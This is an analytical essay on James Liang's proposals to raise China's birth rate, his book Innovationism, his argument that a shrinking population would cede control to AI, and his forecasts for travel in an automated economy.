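### The subsidy arithmetic

Liang's main proposal is to pay parents much more. He told Gordon that each 1% of GDP spent on families raises the fertility rate by about 0.1. YuWa based this estimate on a comparison of spending and fertility across countries in its 2022 report, and said it had found only a correlation.

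His target comes from the October 2026 column. With today's number of women of childbearing age, a fertility rate of 1.0 produces about 8 million births. Liang expects the number of women aged 20 to 39 to fall from 172.85 million in 2025 to 152.23 million in 2030, so keeping births at 8 million will take a rate above 1.1. The arithmetic supports this, since a 12% drop in potential mothers implies a rate of about 1.12 by 2030. Liang puts the 2025 rate at about 0.98, and Yuan Tao (2026), of the China Population and Development Research Center, also puts it just below 1.

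To reach that level and go beyond it, Liang wants parents to receive at least 200,000 yuan per child in total. At 10 million births a year, this comes to 2 trillion yuan. China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) puts 2025 GDP at 140.19 trillion yuan, so the plan would cost 1.43% of GDP and, by his rule, add 0.14 to the fertility rate.

Whether that is enough depends on how the fertility rate would change without it. Liang expects China's rate to follow South Korea's earlier decline and reach 0.78 by 2030 if policy doesn't change. The table applies his rule to several of his 2026 proposals, first assuming the rate would otherwise stay at 0.98, then assuming it would fall as he predicts. Except for the 2 trillion and 4 trillion yuan plans, the costs are based on 8 million births a year.

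| Proposal | Yearly cost (trillion yuan) | Share of GDP | Rate, from 0.98 | Rate, from 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 yuan a month to age 3 | 0.43 | 0.3% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| 1,500 yuan a month to age 6 | 0.86 | 0.6% | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| 200,000 yuan per child | 2.0 | 1.4% | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 yuan a month to age 18 | 3.5 | 2.5% | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| 4 trillion yuan a year | 4.0 | 2.9% | 1.27 | 1.07 |

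Liang's own rule and forecast imply that none of these plans would keep births at 8 million. Under the 2 trillion yuan plan, births would be about 6.5 million in 2030. Raising the fertility rate from 0.78 to 1.1 would take 3.2% of GDP, or around 4.5 trillion yuan a year.

In the same column, however, Liang predicts a much larger effect from much less spending than the 1% rule implies. He says the plan that pays until age three could hold the fertility rate at around 1.1, and that paying until age six could raise it to 1.30. Under the rule, the rates would be at most 1.01 and 1.04. He seems to have had South Korea in mind, since the smaller plan is worth about half of China's GDP per person for each child, much like the Korean payments. South Korea may be a reasonable guide, but he doesn't reconcile these predictions with the 1% rule.

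The amounts Liang proposes also change a good deal. In November 2024 he called for 10 trillion yuan of spending to encourage births, according to The East is Read's *James Jianzhang Liang proposes Beijing invest 10 trillion in birth stimulus*. Caixin (2026) published the 4 trillion yuan figure in January 2026. The monthly 2,000 yuan comes from Liang's *义务教育应该延伸为义务养育* (2026) ("Compulsory education should extend to compulsory child-rearing"), which appeared two weeks after the 2 trillion yuan plan. He wants it paid for every child, and if that includes children already born, payments for under-15s alone would exceed 5 trillion yuan a year.

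China's central and local governments will spend about 110 billion yuan on the current subsidy in 2026, under 0.1% of GDP. Huang says payments per child need to be 20 to 50 times larger to stabilise births.

Liang would pay for the increase with long-term government bonds, repaid from the children's taxes when they grow up. But most of the money would go to parents who would have had the child anyway, and those children's taxes are not a gain from the policy. By his rule, each extra birth costs about 1.75 million yuan, more than 17 times GDP per person. This is less alarming than it sounds because a subsidy moves money to families instead of using it up, and Liang argues that China's weak consumer demand makes this a good time to do it. Still, it is much harder to win support for spending 1.75 million yuan per extra birth than 200,000 yuan per child.

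### Does the money work?

South Korea is the recent case that best supports Liang. He dates its larger subsidies to January 2024 and values them at 58% of GDP per person for each child. Its fertility rate rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025. South Korea has about five births a year per 1,000 people, so the payments cost roughly 0.3% of GDP. Under the 1% rule, spending of that size would raise fertility by only 0.03.

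So the rise was more than twice what the rule predicts. Either cash works better than Liang's rule suggests or other factors also contributed. Couples who had put off weddings during the pandemic were marrying, for example, and some of the payments predate 2024. Two years of data aren't enough to tell. Economists who have studied baby bonuses elsewhere, such as Quebec's in the 1990s, have generally found some increase in births, but part of such an increase can come from couples having children earlier rather than having more.

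In its 2022 report, YuWa noted that France and Sweden spent 3–4% of GDP on families and had fertility rates of 1.8 to 1.9, while southern European countries spent 1–2% and mostly had rates below 1.5. The report also describes Sweden's 480 days of paid parental leave, with 90 days reserved for each parent. If Swedish fathers also do more of the childcare, YuWa's comparison can't separate the effect of spending from that of fathers' childcare.

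Gordon reports that the Harvard economist Claudia Goldin emphasizes the role of fathers. Goldin argues that when women take jobs, men often do little extra at home, so women delay having children until the work is shared more fairly. Xu Jianghong (2026), a social policy researcher in Jiangsu, makes a related criticism of Chinese policy, saying that compensating parents for costs does little about interrupted careers or the fixed division of work between men and women.

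Liang doesn't deny any of this. He told Gordon that husbands and boyfriends should take more responsibility, and he rejects the idea that women should leave the workforce. YuWa also backs longer paternity leave and flexible work. The disagreement is over what matters most, and Goldin's point is a serious problem for the 1% rule. A mother who expects to lose a promotion and do most of the housework may need a very large payment to change her mind, and the rule doesn't account for that.

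Liang's other big proposal is to shorten schooling. In 2016 he told The Beijing News that preparing for entrance exams wasted nearly two years of a teenager's life. He wanted to abolish the *zhongkao*, the exam for entry to senior high school, and cut secondary school from six years to four. Students would then spend three years as undergraduates, and those who went on would do three years of graduate study. Leading universities would concentrate on graduate students and select their own. Scrapping the *zhongkao* would also help migrant workers, whose children often had to return to their home province to sit it. Liang now presents the reform as a way to raise births, since it would spare parents expense and worry and let young people start work sooner. It might also just move the competition to graduate admissions. Liang responded to the risk of corruption by arguing that a university that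 admitted weak students for favours would lose its reputation.

### Paying parents himself

In 2023 Liang's company, Trip.com Group, began paying its own employees 10,000 yuan a year for each newborn child until the child's fifth birthday. It also subsidises egg freezing and gives pregnant employees free taxi rides. In 2025 it extended childcare leave to parents of children up to 18.

In November 2025 Liang put HK$500 million (about $64 million) of his own money into the Genovation Foundation in Hong Kong. Nikkei Asia's *Trip.com entrepreneur grapples with China's population crisis* (2026) reports that the foundation pays full-time doctoral students at the city's universities HK$50,000 for each child born in 2026 or later, and that the parents of five newborns received money in its first week. The foundation also funds policy research, according to AAP's *Dr James Liang Launches HK$500 Million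 "Genovation Foundation" to Address Low Fertility*.

There appear to be no published results from the company's scheme. Employees receive 50,000 yuan per child, close to the 54,000 yuan in the table's smallest plan, which Liang thinks could hold China's fertility rate at 1.1. Trip.com Group is big enough to compare births among its staff before and after 2023 with births among similar workers elsewhere. People who want children may join or stay because of the bonus, so the comparison would have to account for that. Starting the bonus a year earlier in some offices than in others would have given a clearer answer, and Liang knew how to run that kind of trial.

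## Innovationism and his views on AI

In 2016 Liang, who had never sat China's university entrance exam, wrote a mock exam essay for fun, and The Beijing News printed part of it under the title "Prediction". Liang wrote that for several decades AI would solve problems within single specialised fields, but not problems that cut across industries, such as complicated business decisions. Even if computers learned to innovate, he argued, people would vet their work strictly and not let AI take the lead, because the results might escape human control. He added that people might always judge a film or a new dish better than robots, because people know their own needs.

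The first forecast proved wrong within ten years. By 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, prove new theorems and carry out long business tasks. The second also looks doubtful, because AI companies are giving their models a growing share of the companies' research, though people still supervise it.

Liang stood by the first forecast for a while. In a speech after China published its national AI plan in July 2017, he said AI could not replace people at the "macro level", where work draws on many disciplines and on knowledge of society, according to CGTN's *Expert*. By 2026 he was telling Gordon that AI would clearly be able to replace most human jobs. He still holds the view in the other half of the essay, about who should be in charge.

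### What the book argues

In *Innovationism*, Liang (2025) argues that innovating and passing on what people have created give human life its purpose, a view he calls innovationism. According to the publisher's summary, he reasons that humans differ from other living things because they innovate and pass on knowledge, and that living things differ from non-living ones because they evolve, which he treats as innovation and inheritance in genes. He concludes that innovation and heritage are humanity's essence, and that people should protect it by leading innovation themselves, even if AI surpasses them in many fields. He also argues that people should lead innovation because they can decide what values it should serve.

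The argument from essence is incomplete because a trait that sets humans apart is not necessarily worth pursuing. Humans also make war on a scale no other animal does, and that is no reason to do more of it. An AI system that invents things and trains its successors on them is also innovating and passing on knowledge, so someone who cared only about innovation and heritage would have no reason to mind whether humans or AI did it. The case for human leadership therefore has to rest mainly on the argument about values, which is that humans should lead because human purposes are the ones that matter.

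Liang uses "heritage" to mean children as well as technology, art, philosophy and culture. He told Analyse Podcast that the older philosophies and religions contain little about innovation because they date from times when people saw little progress in a lifetime. He thinks the Confucian tradition comes closest to what he wants because of its emphasis on lineage. For example, some Chinese families keep a book in which successful ancestors wrote down their values. Someone first had to create those values, and they survived because later generations found them useful. Liang therefore measures an innovation by how much heritage it leaves, and says a good one lasts.

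But bad ideas can also last, as foot-binding did in China for centuries. Liang adds a second test, that a value system should have a good effect on later generations, but he doesn't explain how to apply it. Lasting influence also doesn't help much with a decision today, because nobody can measure it until long afterwards.

The book connects his philosophy with his population campaign by comparing having a child to innovating, since both are hard and uncertain. Liang worries that people will give up on both if they can live pleasantly on their parents' savings or a government income. He thinks the weakest link in innovation is the individual, because no company or state can plan a breakthrough. For people who don't see themselves as inventors, he suggests smaller things, such as finding a hiking trail that is beautiful at a certain time of day and taking others there, or raising a family.

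### A formula for innovation

The book also has a model of how much a country can innovate:

Innovation capacity = population size × population capability × (internal exchange + external exchange)

| Term | What Liang means | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More talent, and more users whose behaviour improves products | Examples, mainly American and Chinese internet and AI companies |
| Capability | People with the means and skills to innovate; ageing lowers it | His data on founders in 82 countries, for the ageing part |
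| Internal exchange | Contact between people within the country | Analogy with connections between brain cells |
| External exchange | Contact with people abroad | The same analogy |

Liang told Analyse Podcast that his model of innovation drew on the human brain and large AI models, where connections matter even more than the number of cells. The analogy is a reasonable way to think about research, but it can't show that a country's innovation follows his formula. The formula has no units for exchange, and multiplying the terms is a strong assumption.

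Suppose a country has a population size of 1, a capability of 1, internal exchange of 0.8 and external exchange of 0.2, so its capacity is 1. If its population halves and nothing else changes, its capacity falls to 0.5. If internal exchange also halves, because there are fewer people to talk to, capacity falls to 0.3. This is why Liang thinks population decline is so damaging. But doubling capability would bring capacity back from 0.5 to 1, so the formula supports spending on education as much as spending on births.

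China's recent history suggests the same. Liang says that people saw China as a low-cost producer 20 years ago, and that it now dominates in electric cars. Its population grew by less than a tenth in that time, so most of the change must have come from capability and exchange. China's size didn't produce those gains, though it may have increased their effect, as Liang would say.

He also uses population to forecast the technology race between the United States and China. *Interview with James Liang on Demography and Innovation* (Bi, 2026) summarizes his view that the outcome will depend largely on which population ages first. Liang is optimistic about China for the next 10 to 20 years and pessimistic after that, when today's small generation of children reaches working age. The United States has about a quarter of China's population, so under his formula it would need a younger workforce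 and more exchange to pull ahead, and immigration helps with both.

### Would more people keep control of AI?

Liang's newest argument for births is that a shrinking population will "yield our control to AI", as he put it to Gordon. Taken with what he said on the podcast, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI is becoming able to do most human jobs, including much of the work of innovation.
2. Human populations are shrinking. China's is on course to halve with each generation.
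3. Staying in charge of AI takes a large number of educated, hard-working people to understand and manage what it does.
4. With fewer of them, society will leave more and more decisions to AI.
5. People who leave the important decisions to AI will end up as its children, loved but no longer in control, or as something like house cats.

The image of children comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, who has suggested teaching AI to care for humans as a mother would. Liang instead wants humans to stay the masters.

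The weak points are the third and fourth steps. Liang supports them by comparing the number of human brain cells in the world with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside AI models. He thinks humans are ahead by a factor of between tens of thousands and a million, and that AI will overtake them in 10 or 15 years. The comparison is loose, since a parameter is more like a connection between brain cells than a cell. But even if he is right, more births would hardly help, because babies born now would still be at school when AI overtook humans. AI would have to grow about 1.85-fold a year to close a 10,000-fold gap in 15 years, and about fourfold a year to close a million-fold gap in ten. At those rates, doubling the world's population overnight would delay the crossover by six to 14 months.

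His other numbers cause a similar problem. Liang says about 2% of people are innovators today and expects this to rise to 5% or perhaps 10%, because there will be little routine work left. He gives no source for these figures. In a country of 1.4 billion, 2% is 28 million people. If the population halved and the share rose to 5%, the number would rise to 35 million, though they would be older on average, which Liang would count against them.

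Control also depends on more than the number of people. A few directors control Trip.com Group and its large workforce because the law gives them authority over the company. Even companies with plenty of staff often automate decisions, as Trip.com Group did with its price-adjustment tools, because software is faster and cheaper. A larger population would have the same incentive to automate.

Liang is more convincing when he talks about countries. A small country, he says, can only buy AI products from the United States and China and leave most critical decisions to them. This dependence is real, and Singapore could still have to buy its AI abroad even if it doubled its births. But losing control to foreign companies and governments is a different danger from losing it to AI.

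Liang proposes one other safeguard, education. He thinks people will need to learn more in the age of AI, because they can't make sense of what it produces without a simple model of the world in their own heads. That is sensible, and it would help a small population as much as a large one. The 2016 essay also called for strict human review of AI's innovations, but Liang doesn't say in his 2026 interviews who should carry it out or what powers reviewers should have to stop a system. The book covers the ethics of AI, along with virtual reality, gene technology and space travel. When the podcast's host asked which of the book's frontier technologies worried him most, Liang said he worried more about population.

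*Society's refusal to have enough babies is what will save it* (Bove, 2023) reported the opposite view, held by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that low birth rates would protect society from the existential threat of AI.

### If AI does the research

Liang told Gordon that the human resources a society puts into research determine how many patents and how much know-how it produces. This was a fair assumption while only humans could do research. If AI can do it too, the research workforce depends on chips and electricity as well as births, and it can expand without waiting 25 years for new researchers to grow up. Acemoglu and colleagues found a link between scarce young workers and labour-saving technology, which makes this more plausible.

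Caixin's *梁建章：AI时代，人口规模还重要吗？* (2026) ("Does population size still matter in the AI age?") introduces a conversation with Liang by raising the best objection to his argument. It asks whether innovation still depends on population once AI replaces human labour.

Part of his answer, in Yicai Global's *Trip.Com*, is that innovation still depends on humans because only they understand their own needs. But a company doesn't need a growing population to find out what people want, and it can learn a great deal from half a billion customers. Liang's stronger argument is that nobody knows where the next breakthrough will come from, so a country does best with many researchers trying different paths. A million people with different lives would probably try a wider range of ideas than a million copies of one AI model. How far this limits AI research is an open question, and developers could respond by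 training more varied models.

Liang's main answer to the argument that AI could supply the missing researchers is that a declining population, besides innovating less, would lose the capacity "to stay in control of innovation itself", as he told Gordon. If AI does supply them, he can give up his claim that innovation will stall and still worry about control, because people would have even more machine-made research to supervise. He would then have to show that the shortage of supervisors comes from too few births, since too little training or authority could also cause it.

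Another difficulty is that Liang talks about the effects of population decline over several generations, but expects AI to overtake human brainpower in 10 or 15 years. The economist Scott Sumner suggests in *Fertility and the AI event horizon* that rapid AI progress might make it impossible to forecast any social trend, including fertility, beyond a certain point. If so, Liang's population forecasts for later in the century are much less certain than they look from the arithmetic of births.

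### Why AI could raise or lower births

Liang thinks AI can both encourage and discourage births. If it saves labour, young people could have more time and money for bigger families. But Gordon points out that some workplace data so far shows AI leading people to work longer hours.

AI could take the jobs in which young people start their careers. In his October 2026 article on child-rearing, Liang argues that entry-level jobs pay relatively little and are easy to replace, while senior jobs demand more skill. Young people respond by staying in education, and they marry and have children later. He told the podcast that internships are disappearing too, and that people may end up paying tuition to get one.

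According to the article, the average age at which Chinese women have their first child rose from 24.3 in 2006 to 28.63 in 2024. But it had already reached 27.22 in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so AI can't have caused most of the rise. The figures fit Liang's point about education, but his claim that AI will delay first births further is a forecast.

He doesn't estimate which effect is larger, though a summary on his Caixin column page says that AI will make it harder for young people to have children if the state gives no support. Caixin's *China's Demographic Crisis Requires a Radical Solution* (2026) argues for paying parents a salary. It describes the problem as one of distribution, in which AI brings society more wealth and leisure but young parents are short of both money and time. This fits his call for much larger child subsidies.

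In October he also suggested that young people could start a family before a career. He argues that few jobs will last a lifetime, and that raising children teaches empathy and how to make decisions under uncertainty, skills that will matter more at work. He accepts that this is only realistic if the state pays most of the cost. Even then, a 23-year-old with a baby would compete for jobs against people who had spent those years on a master's degree, and Liang offers no evidence that employers would value parenting as highly as the degree.

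Cheap entertainment may also affect fertility. The 2026 Caixin commentary *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* mentions AI's expansion of entertainment alongside its warning about fertility. Liang has a similar worry about travel.

### Travel when machines do the work

On 19 November 2026, Liang told Trip.com Group's partners at the company's summit that travel would keep growing as AI took over other work. Eastmoney's *梁建章：旅行不可能被AI或者机器人替代 中国入境游的增长潜力非常大* (2026) reports his argument that AI can't replace a trip, because somebody has to move the traveller from one place to another. He also said that people with less work would have more time, and that many of them would spend it travelling.

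The argument also depends on prices. As 快科技's *AI替代大量人类工作后干什么* (2026) explains, Liang expects automation to make clothes and household appliances cheaper, and AI to do the same for games and short videos. Travel is harder to automate, so its price should hold steady or rise, and it should take a growing share of spending. Economists have long observed this pattern in services where productivity rises slowly, such as education and live music.

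He expects ordinary leisure, sightseeing and business travel to grow by about 6% a year, health and sports travel by 8% to 10%, and festivals at tourist sites by more than 10%. In his theory of innovation, travel is a way to increase a country's exchange with the rest of the world.

Liang has an obvious commercial interest in this forecast, since he is a shareholder in Trip.com Group and was speaking to its suppliers. In the same speech he promised at least 15 billion yuan of promotion over five years and said he hoped 200 million international visitors would come to China in that time. But he had already made the forecast in the 2016 essay, where he predicted that once robots did the work and everything else was cheap, travel would be the only luxury left, and that in a century or two it might be the biggest industry after health.

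The forecast doesn't account for who will have the money. People who lose their jobs to AI will have time to travel, but they can't pay for hotels unless they share in the wealth AI creates. Liang himself mentioned another risk, that games and virtual worlds will offer easy satisfaction and weaken people's wish to explore.

Travel could also grow without Trip.com Group growing with it. Liang told Analyse Podcast that AI will threaten companies that only organise information. He said his own company is safer because it tracks rooms and seats that change by the minute and because customers trust it. He also expects AI agents to become quite reliable in time, at least with information that doesn't change often. If they can eventually handle live prices and bookings too, a traveller's agent could book directly with the hotel, which would then pay no commission.
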